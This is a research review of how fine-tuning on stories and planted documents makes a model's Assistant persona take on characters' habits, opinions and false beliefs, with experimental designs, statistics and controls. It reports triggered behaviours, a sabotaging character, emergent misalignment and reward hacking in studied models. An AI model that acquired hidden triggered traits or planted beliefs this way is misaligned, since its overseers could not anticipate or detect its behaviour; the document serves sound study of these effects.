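This design has no separate selection stage. Both characters appear equally often in the training data, and nothing in the data suggests that the Assistant is either of them. Any preference for one marker must come from what the model has already learned about the Assistant, or from how the Assistant behaves in the conversation before the trigger.

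Kimi-K2.6 showed the friendly helper's marker in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect: the Assistant takes on more from characters that resemble it. The friendly helper's marker was also more common than the marker of each of four other rivals. The gap between the friendly helper's marker and the rival's was smallest, at about 30% versus 20%, when the rival was the person seeking help, who is polite but has the opposite role.

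The other three rivals were a saboteur, who sounds like a confident expert but whose advice always makes things worse; a sarcastic helper whose advice is sound; and a colleague who works through the problem as an equal. The helpers are hard to tell apart by the stories' style, so the model seems to have distinguished them partly by the quality of their advice.

The effect also appeared with a different trigger and different markers. After a rude outburst, one character talked like a pirate and the other like someone in a Shakespeare play, and the Assistant again favoured the friendly helper's style. Both markers were less common in GPT-4.1 than in Kimi-K2.6, but the friendly helper's was still the more common of the two.

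In these tests, the Assistant has already been helpful for two turns when the user forbids something. The conversation so far resembles a story about a friendly helper more than one about a dismissive helper, and this could explain the result even if the model has no fixed representation of the Assistant's character. The researchers also put the trigger in the user's first message, before the Assistant had said anything. Both markers became less common, but the friendly helper's still appeared more often than the dismissive helper's. This suggests that the model represents the Assistant as helpful from the start, and that the Assistant's behaviour during the conversation strengthens the effect.

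### Giving the Assistant another personality

If resemblance matters, changing the Assistant's personality should change which marker appears. The researchers tested this by adding system prompts to the trained models that asked for a dismissive, sarcastic or sabotaging manner. Under the dismissive and sarcastic prompts, the rival's marker became more common than the friendly helper's. The models had therefore learned both habits and usually showed the one that matched their current personality. The sabotage prompt and a prompt to act like the user's colleague had weaker effects, mostly suppressing the friendly helper's marker.

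Another experiment made the Assistant resemble a rival character in steps. The rival was a helper who gives good advice but is sarcastic, writes numbered lists, and ends every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers added these three features to the system prompt one at a time, while telling the model to avoid the others. As they added features, the friendly helper's marker became less common and the rival's generally became more common. With all three, the friendly helper's marker almost disappeared.

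The features were added in two orders, and in both, two features were enough to put the rival's marker ahead. In one order, these were the French sentence and the lists, and the prompt asked for a polite reply without sarcasm. A polite assistant therefore took after a sarcastic character. Resemblance in this experiment depends on the layout and language of a reply as well as on personality.

Chat models have a well-established Assistant, so the researchers repeated the rival-pair experiment with a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base. They trained it directly on the stories, without the user-and-assistant format. They then tested it with prompts that began with sample dialogues introducing either a helpful AI assistant or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant favoured the friendly helper's marker over all five rivals'. Fred favoured the dismissive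 and sarcastic characters' markers, but still took after the friendly helper more than the colleague or the help-seeker, perhaps because his role is to answer questions, even if he does it badly.

In the chat models' training data, the Assistant wrote all the stories, and an assistant that keeps writing about bees may also like to talk about them. This replication rules out that explanation because the base model's training data contained no Assistant.

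The effect in the base model became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like ordinary pretraining data, but simple triggered habits survived mixing with ordinary chat data. Stories make up only part of a commercial model's training data, and few of them repeat a single habit thousands of times, so these experiments probably exaggerate how much any one type of character would influence a model in practice.

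### Otters, octopuses and universities

Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference the Assistant responds to. The university experiment changes only the university named in each story. The researchers wrote stories about helpers who own items such as a university mug or sweatshirt, with a placeholder for the university's name. When the other person admits to being confused, the helper starts mentioning otters in some stories and octopuses in others. In one dataset, the researchers filled in names such as Yale and Cambridge for the otter helpers, and less prestigious ones such as Wichita State for the octopus helpers. A second dataset had the same stories with the two groups of universities swapped.

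GPT-4.1 showed the marker of the helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the other marker in 21.7%. The stories were otherwise identical, so the difference must come from the names. Nobody had trained the Assistant to say it attended a university.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The researchers tried three pairs of animals, each with both heavy and light narration, and the elite marker was ahead in all six comparisons, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. In Kimi-K2.6, the rates were 44.7% and 13.0% with one learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. With a learning rate five times higher and larger batches, they were 26.5% and 23.3%, which is no clear difference. The main experiments with rival personalities used those same settings and the effect was easy to see, so a university's name is evidently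 a much weaker cue than a character's manner.

The researchers suggest that the Assistant may happen to resemble graduates of elite universities because it knows a lot about technical subjects, or that representing it as such a person helped the model do well in post-training. They note that ChatGPT often names the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when asked where it would have gone to university. Another explanation is that models give more weight to prestigious sources. But respect for authority seems an unlikely reason for a model to start talking about otters. Slocum and colleagues' results on the authority of sources also count against this explanation, although their documents didn't set rival sources against each other.

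A more mundane possibility is that famous universities appear more often in pretraining data, so a model learns new associations with them more easily. The personality experiments largely rule out this kind of explanation, because a system prompt could make the rival's marker the stronger one. The university experiments included no such reversal. Researchers could tell the Assistant in a system prompt that it had studied at Wichita State and check whether the other animal becomes the stronger marker.

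### University names and moral views

To test whether university names also affect which opinions the Assistant adopts, the researchers used them in their stories about protecting future generations or helping people alive today. These stories have no trigger. The researchers gave elite universities to the characters who focus on the future in one dataset and to those who focus on the present in another. In a control dataset, they assigned the universities at random.

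The table shows how often the models favoured the future, in answers to open questions and in choices between fictional charities.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Random universities | Elite characters favour the future | Elite characters favour the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 25% | 28% | 55% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, charities | 16% | 69% | 72% | 45% |
| Kimi-K2.6, open questions | 23% | 61% | 84% | 62% |
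| Kimi-K2.6, charities | 13% | 63% | 82% | 69% |

Even with universities assigned at random, the stories shifted three of the four results considerably. They also made GPT-4.1 take a side on almost all the open questions, which it had done much less often before. The best comparison is therefore between the two datasets that link universities to opinions, since they contain the same arguments in the same numbers. In all four tests, the model was more likely to favour the future when the elite characters did, by 13 to 34 percentage points. Comparisons with the control are less consistent. For example, giving elite universities to the characters focused on the present didn't move Kimi-K2.6 towards the present at all. There is good evidence that the university names have some effect, but it isn't clear that they can shift a model equally well in either direction.

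### A difficulty for the persona selection model

The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model. Under the model's rule, what matters is what sort of character would give a certain output, and a third-person story about two strangers is hardly evidence about the Assistant who tells it. Many of the habits are also arbitrary. Pretraining data is unlikely to contain a well-defined character who is helpful and polite but starts talking about bees when someone forbids something, for fine-tuning to select.

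They propose that the model matches internal states instead. Let L(x) be the model's internal state after it has read a text x up to the trigger, and let B be the behaviour that follows. The stories teach the model that

L(story) → B

In a chat, the model is in a different state, L(chat). The more similar L(chat) is to L(story), the more likely B becomes. A helpful character in a story puts the model in a state similar to the one the Assistant puts it in during a chat, but a dismissive character doesn't. The states also differ because the story is fiction about humans and the chat is a conversation with an AI, but this difference evidently doesn't prevent the transfer.

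A defender of the persona selection model can reply that the stories don't need to say anything about the Assistant. They can teach the model something new about helpful people, and the Assistant is already a helpful character. In terms of probability, the rate of a marker is a sum over characters:

P(marker) = sum over c of P(c) × P(marker | c)

Here P(c) is the probability that the Assistant is currently a character of type c, and the second factor is how often that type shows the marker after the trigger. Training on insecure code would change P(c), while the stories could change the second factor without changing P(c). A system prompt then changes P(c) without further training, which explains why the markers reverse.

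Suppose the model has learned each type's habit equally well and expects it 60% of the time. If the Assistant is the friendly type in five cases out of six and the dismissive type in the sixth, the markers appear at rates of 50% and 10%, as in the experiment. The same calculation gives an implausible result for the help-seeker. To produce rates of 30% and 20%, the Assistant would have to be someone seeking help in two cases out of five, yet it spends the whole conversation answering questions. The model more likely learned some of the habit as something polite people do, whatever their role. The defender can accept that, but then the explanation relies on similarity between characters and comes close to the one the researchers propose.

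Marks and colleagues also argue that the model draws on human personas when it simulates the Assistant. Their example is a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. They expect facts learned from documents to affect the Assistant too, and they describe post-training as refining a character, not just choosing one. An odd new habit is compatible with these claims. The results are stronger evidence against a strict version of their account, in which fine-tuning only picks among complete characters from pretraining.

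They also discuss the possibility that a model simulates a whole story with the Assistant as one of its characters, and that the plot can lead the Assistant to do things it never intended. This fits the sabotage experiment fairly well. The model may have learned that helpers turn on people who insult them, and then continued a chat with a rude user in the same way.

Two of the findings are harder to explain with personas. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters didn't influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI and draws on what it has learned about how AIs behave, so AI characters should have more influence. The other finding is that the polite assistant took after a sarcastic character because it wrote lists and a sentence in French. Matching states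 explains this easily, since the state reflects everything about the text, including its format. A persona account has to treat formatting habits as clues to who is speaking. That is reasonable, but it means almost any feature of a text could count as part of a persona.

The researchers' own account has a similar weakness. They don't specify how to calculate the similarity between two states, so for now they infer it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the Assistant had taken after graduates of less prestigious universities, the researchers could have concluded that it was more similar to those graduates.

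An independent measure of similarity would help, and the "Assistant Axis" may provide one. Researchers at Anthropic found this axis by comparing how models internally represent many different roles. The representations differed mainly in how much each role resembles the Assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. A story character's position on the axis, measured before any fine-tuning, could predict how strongly the Assistant will take after that character.

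## Measuring selection and ruling out other explanations

After the selection stage, researchers must decide whether the planted character explains the model's new behavior. A well-designed score rules out some other explanations through the way it is calculated, but each of the others needs its own control.

### Scoring the two assistants

Take the experiment with Tavrin and Oskel, the invented assistants whose markers, clock repair and salt mining, swap places between two versions of the documents. Suppose that after fine-tuning on replies that end in summaries, which is Tavrin's habit, the two copies of the model use the markers at these invented rates:

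| Documents | Tavrin's marker | Oskel's marker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% (clocks) | 10% (salt) | 30 points |
| Version 2 | 35% (salt) | 12% (clocks) | 23 points |

The mean gap is 26.5 points. Each gap combines the advantage of being Tavrin's marker, s, with any advantage that clocks have over salt, m:

s + m = 30 and s − m = 23, so s = 26.5 and m = 3.5

If clocks had all the advantage, the gaps would be equal and opposite, and their mean would be zero.

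The researchers then repeat the experiment with Oskel's cue. Suppose Tavrin's marker now trails by 14.5 points. The effect of the cue is half the difference between the two results, (26.5 + 14.5) / 2 = 20.5 points. The remaining 6 points of the 26.5-point lead are a general lean towards Tavrin. The researchers also need the rates from before the selection stage, since Tavrin's marker can take the lead because Oskel's became rarer.

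The tests should include a trait that neither assistant has, to show whether the training changed the model more generally. But stability on that trait means little by itself. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a model told that it likes or dislikes risk. If its favourite colour stays the same, the description may have affected only its attitude to risk, or the model may have ignored the description, and only a question about risk can show which.

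The markers also have to measure what the researchers think they measure. In the first version of the Dispatch task, the charter left some cases undecided, and the models then fell back on the cheapest crew, which mixed the two motives together. Baines and colleagues rewrote the charter to give one answer every time, and set the prices so that the control model chose roughly evenly. In their Python 4 experiment, more document training led to more correct programs, even on problems whose reference solutions used the rules missing from fine-tuning. The models had found ways to solve these problems without those rules, so the correct programs were not evidence that they had adopted the rules.

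### Counting training runs

The 1,000 answers from each copy make the rates in the table precise only for those two models. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so a second run with the same data can produce a model that behaves differently. Asking the first model more questions can't reveal such differences between runs.

For k training runs and n answers in total, the standard error of a rate is roughly:

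√(r² / k + a² / n)

Here r is the spread between runs and a is the spread between individual answers. For a marker that appears 40% of the time, a is about 49 points. If r is 5 points, one run with 1,000 answers has a standard error of 5.2 points, and increasing that to 10,000 answers reduces the error only to 5.0. Splitting the original 1,000 answers across four runs of 250 reduces it to 2.9.

A spread of 5 points is realistic. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. Two scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. That gap is larger than the effect of any change to the data or method in the study. The paper estimates that detecting the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition. Some behaviour hardly varied, though. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek. In the most extreme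 case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs. The main effect was still clear, because fine-tuning made the models more harmful every time.

The control models in Dispatch give a rough idea of the noise there. Four control versions of Gemma 3 27B, none trained on planted documents, differed mainly in their amount of ordinary training text. After the same ambiguous demonstrations, they chose the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time. The 53-point difference between the charter model and its control in GLM-4.5-Air is much too large to be noise of this size. The 11-point gain in Gemma 3 27B on clauses missing from the fine-tuning is less secure, although it comes from a different test.

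For Tavrin and Oskel, the sensible unit of analysis is a pair of runs, one for each version of the documents. If four pairs give mean gaps of 31, 24, 28 and 23 points, the overall mean is again 26.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 32. Each pair should repeat the document training as well as the fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning several times in one experiment, but always from the same document-trained models, which leaves out the variation from document training.

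### When the training taught the marker directly

If the selection examples or the documents contain sample replies about clocks, the model may just be repeating replies it was trained on. As in the cheese experiments, researchers need to compare the effect of both stages combined with the effect of each stage alone.

Checking the model between the stages isn't enough to rule out direct teaching. When Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples from the charter documents for Gemma 3 12B, the model still chose the charter's crew in 38% of conflict cases before the demonstrations, the same rate as with the examples. The large difference appeared only after the demonstrations, so the examples had evidently taught the model something that didn't show earlier, perhaps how to apply the rules. Researchers therefore need to remove such examples and repeat the whole experiment.

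Researchers can also vary the number of documents. If the fine-tuning brings out something the documents planted, the effect should usually grow with more documents. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a similar idea in an artificial world where each task had a normal and a misaligned version. The misaligned version made up between 32.5% and 100% of the pretraining data. All the models then learned the normal version before getting a few steps of misaligned training on one task in one subject. When that task was hard, the misalignment spread further to other subjects in models that had seen more misaligned data in pretraining, but the amount made little difference when the task was easy. So if the effect on a simple marker doesn't grow with more documents, that is weak evidence against selection, especially as even the lowest share in this experiment may have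 been enough.

### Names, instructions and wording

A model may also have learned from the documents that clock repair is a good source of examples for anyone. Researchers can check this by giving the trained model another assistant's name, as in the experiments that asked Qwen3-32B the same questions under the names Qwen and Claude. If the marker is equally common under every name, it isn't specific to Tavrin. If it's absent under the other name, researchers must also show that it appears under Tavrin's, since a model that learned nothing from the documents wouldn't show it under either name.

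Tavrin's name in a prompt may also act as an instruction to role-play. In one experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues left out the names of their historical figures and instead put up to 32 first-person facts about a person's life in the prompt. The model then represented the person's false beliefs as less false than similar claims the person would have rejected. Neutral facts, or facts taken from other people's lives, didn't have this effect. This rules out the name as the cause, but the model could still treat a prompt full of biography as an invitation to role-play. Fine-tuning the model on a cue and then testing it with no system prompt is a cleaner control.

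The model could also link particular words without representing a character. For example, summaries often begin with phrases such as "in short", which a model might connect with clocks. The rival pairs with swapped markers in *Story Imprinting* are a good control because both characters react to the same words. If the model had only linked those words to the markers, it would produce both markers equally, but the Assistant favoured the friendly helper's marker. The two helpers use different language before the trigger, but that can't explain all of the effect, because it persisted when the trigger came in the user's first message.

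Some models in that study answered the trigger with descriptive prose, as if continuing a story. The researchers excluded those replies and showed how many remained. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the Assistant, but their number matters because they are themselves a sign of copying. In Dispatch, Baines and colleagues kept ten of their 100 prompt layouts for testing. They also tried varied reply formats in training, which made no major difference to the documents' effect. For Tavrin, researchers could write the cue in many ways and ask some test questions in another language.

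### One constant direction

Fine-tuning can change a great many weights and still have a simple effect on a model's internal activity. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, v, that researchers add to the activity h at some layer:

h′ = h + v

According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuning does something close to this in several well-known cases of out-of-context reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

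- The model always chose the risky option, or always the safe one. The test was whether it then described itself as risky or safe.
- It did the same only in response to a trigger, and the test was whether it could report having one.
- It learned distances and directions from a city with a codename such as "City 12345", and then had to identify the city.
- It predicted the outputs of a mathematical function with a codename, and then had to describe the function.

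The researchers trained a small adapter on a single layer and examined what it added to the model's activity at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks without a trigger, the additions lay almost exactly along one line. The researchers then trained a steering vector directly, instead of an adapter. On the tests for these three tasks, the vector did at least as well as the adapters.

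For the model trained to play safe, the words closest to the adapter's direction included "cautious", terms for reduction in several languages, and "clarinet". The direction for Tokyo was closest to meaningless fragments. Training repeatedly on the same function produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so there isn't a single direction for each function.

The word "constant" needs qualification because, in the city and function tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename, so it acted more like a definition than a general change of mood. A vector added at one fixed position also produced the triggered behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, apparently by changing how the model used the trigger earlier in the prompt. However, neither the vector nor the adapters enabled the model to report the trigger.

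The proposed explanation is that the model already represents the relevant concept, and training finds a vector that pushes the model's activations towards it. If the concept is a character, this could be how training selects that character. A single direction is a rival explanation to selection only if the vector produces the marker independently of what the model learned about the character.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with Tavrin. Instead of fine-tuning the copy in which Tavrin likes clocks, they would train a vector on it, then add that vector to the copy in which Tavrin likes salt mining. The second copy should then bring up salt mining if the vector selects Tavrin, or clocks if the vector carries the habit itself. If it brought up salt mining, researchers still wouldn't know whether it links salt mining to Tavrin or directly to summaries.

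Existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. System prompts reversed the markers in *Story Imprinting*, which is hard to explain if training pushed every reply towards the same marker. But the trigger task shows that a constant vector can have different effects in different contexts. The results also come from one model with short answers, and adapters on all layers did poorly on the city and function tests, so ordinary fine-tuning may work differently. Mukherjee and colleagues found one such difference. When they fine-tuned only three consecutive layers, unsafe advice generally spread less to other subjects when those layers were later in the model. They found no such trend when they added a vector at different layers.

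### Playing a character or sharing its beliefs

Even if the fine-tuning selected Tavrin, the model may be playing Tavrin without accepting what Tavrin believes. Sturgeon and colleagues compared several ways of inducing a character. In addition to the probe, they had the model state one of the character's false beliefs, asked whether it was sure, and tested whether it used the belief to answer a further question. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

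| Training | Shift from false towards true | Defends the belief | Reasons from the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | 5% | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 12% | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 28% | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts from a short description of a character's voice and outlook. The model learns to prefer in-character replies to its ordinary ones, then trains on self-descriptions written as the character. Models trained this way also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, while lighter methods didn't lower the probe's truth scores for modern facts.

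In matched controls, the model trained on 300 replies defended only 0.5% of the false claims that its character would have rejected. For Open Character Training, the figure was 13.5%, so some of its 62% probably reflects a general reluctance to back down. The misaligned model defended false statements more often than true ones (56% against 35%), which such reluctance wouldn't explain. The model trained on 300 replies was more likely to defend statements that the probe scored as truer, but the correlation was only 0.21, so neither the probe nor the challenges can replace the other.

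Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already has, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. This complicates persona accounts, since emergent misalignment is their best-known example of selection. The comparison is not exact, though, because the misaligned model was tested on statements about atrocities and AI dominance, while the historical characters were tested on claims such as the existence of the aether. The historical characters also had a system prompt during the test, which may have kept the role apart from the model's usual beliefs. Training budget is unlikely to explain the difference, because characters trained with the same method and number of examples still showed smaller shifts.

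Clock repair can't be true or false, so this kind of test needs a different marker. Researchers could give Tavrin and Oskel different false beliefs about an obscure subject, swap those beliefs between versions, and add a third falsehood that neither assistant believes. If the Assistant states Tavrin's belief but drops it when challenged, the selection may be real but shallow.

### Two predictors without a planted character

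A persona explanation is more useful if it predicts something that simpler measurements don't. Mukherjee and colleagues' equation predicts how often a trait appears outside the training subject from how often it appears inside it:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a rate of 50% in the training subject predicts 31% elsewhere, and 84% predicts 54%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moves a model along the line, while training different layers can change the line's slope. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery.

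*The Persona Hierarchy Model* instead measures how far the system prompt used in fine-tuning moves a model from its default persona. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts, once under each system prompt and once without one, and took the distance between the averages. They compared this distance with narrowness, which is the rate of the trained behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour tended to be narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The mean correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

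This measure can be calculated before fine-tuning, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues need the rate in the training subject afterwards. But it is less precise and predicts only which prompts will give relatively narrow results. In one control, the researchers trained the model to respond under one unrelated role as it would under another. The distance hardly changed (from 0.0221 to 0.0211), but later flattery became less narrow (from 26.0 to 16.9 points) and reward hacking became narrower (from 18.5 to 26.0), so something other than distance must also affect narrowness.

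Neither predictor specifies which unseen trait will appear. Both copies in the Tavrin experiment learn to write summaries from the same examples, at about the same rate and under the same prompt, so without information about the documents, both predictors give the same amount of clock repair for each copy. Selection predicts more clock repair in the copy whose documents associate clocks with Tavrin. Researchers could fit a separate line for each copy, but they would still need the documents to explain why the lines differ.

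The predictors are still useful for planning a test. If the selection stage uses a distinctive system prompt, Tavrin could appear only under that prompt, so researchers should look for the marker under several prompts before concluding that selection failed. They should also ask every model the same questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, so some questions may be more likely than others to bring out a trait, whatever the documents contain.

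### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that the researchers have repeated the training enough times to trust the differences.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The marker follows the cued character in both versions, and the other cue brings out the other character | Selection, provided that the documents keep cue and marker apart |
| The same marker leads in both versions, whoever has it | A link from pretraining, or a marker that is easier to learn |
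| Tavrin's marker leads after either cue | A general lean towards Tavrin |
| The marker is already common before the selection stage | Direct teaching by the documents, or an existing link between Tavrin and the Assistant |
| The effect disappears without sample replies in the documents | Imitation, or a skill that the model learned from the samples |
| The marker is equally common under every name | A general belief or habit |
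| The marker appears only when the prompt names Tavrin | An instruction to play Tavrin, or a character tied to the name |
| The marker appears only with wording close to the training text | Copied wording |
| A vector from the clocks copy brings out salt mining in the other copy | A direction that works through what the documents planted |
| The same vector brings out clocks in both copies | A direction that carries the habit itself |
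| The Assistant states Tavrin's false belief but gives it up when challenged | A character that the model plays without sharing its beliefs |
| The model recalls Tavrin well but never shows the marker | Failed selection, or a character confined to contexts that the test missed |
| The model can't recall Tavrin | Failed planting, which leaves selection untested |
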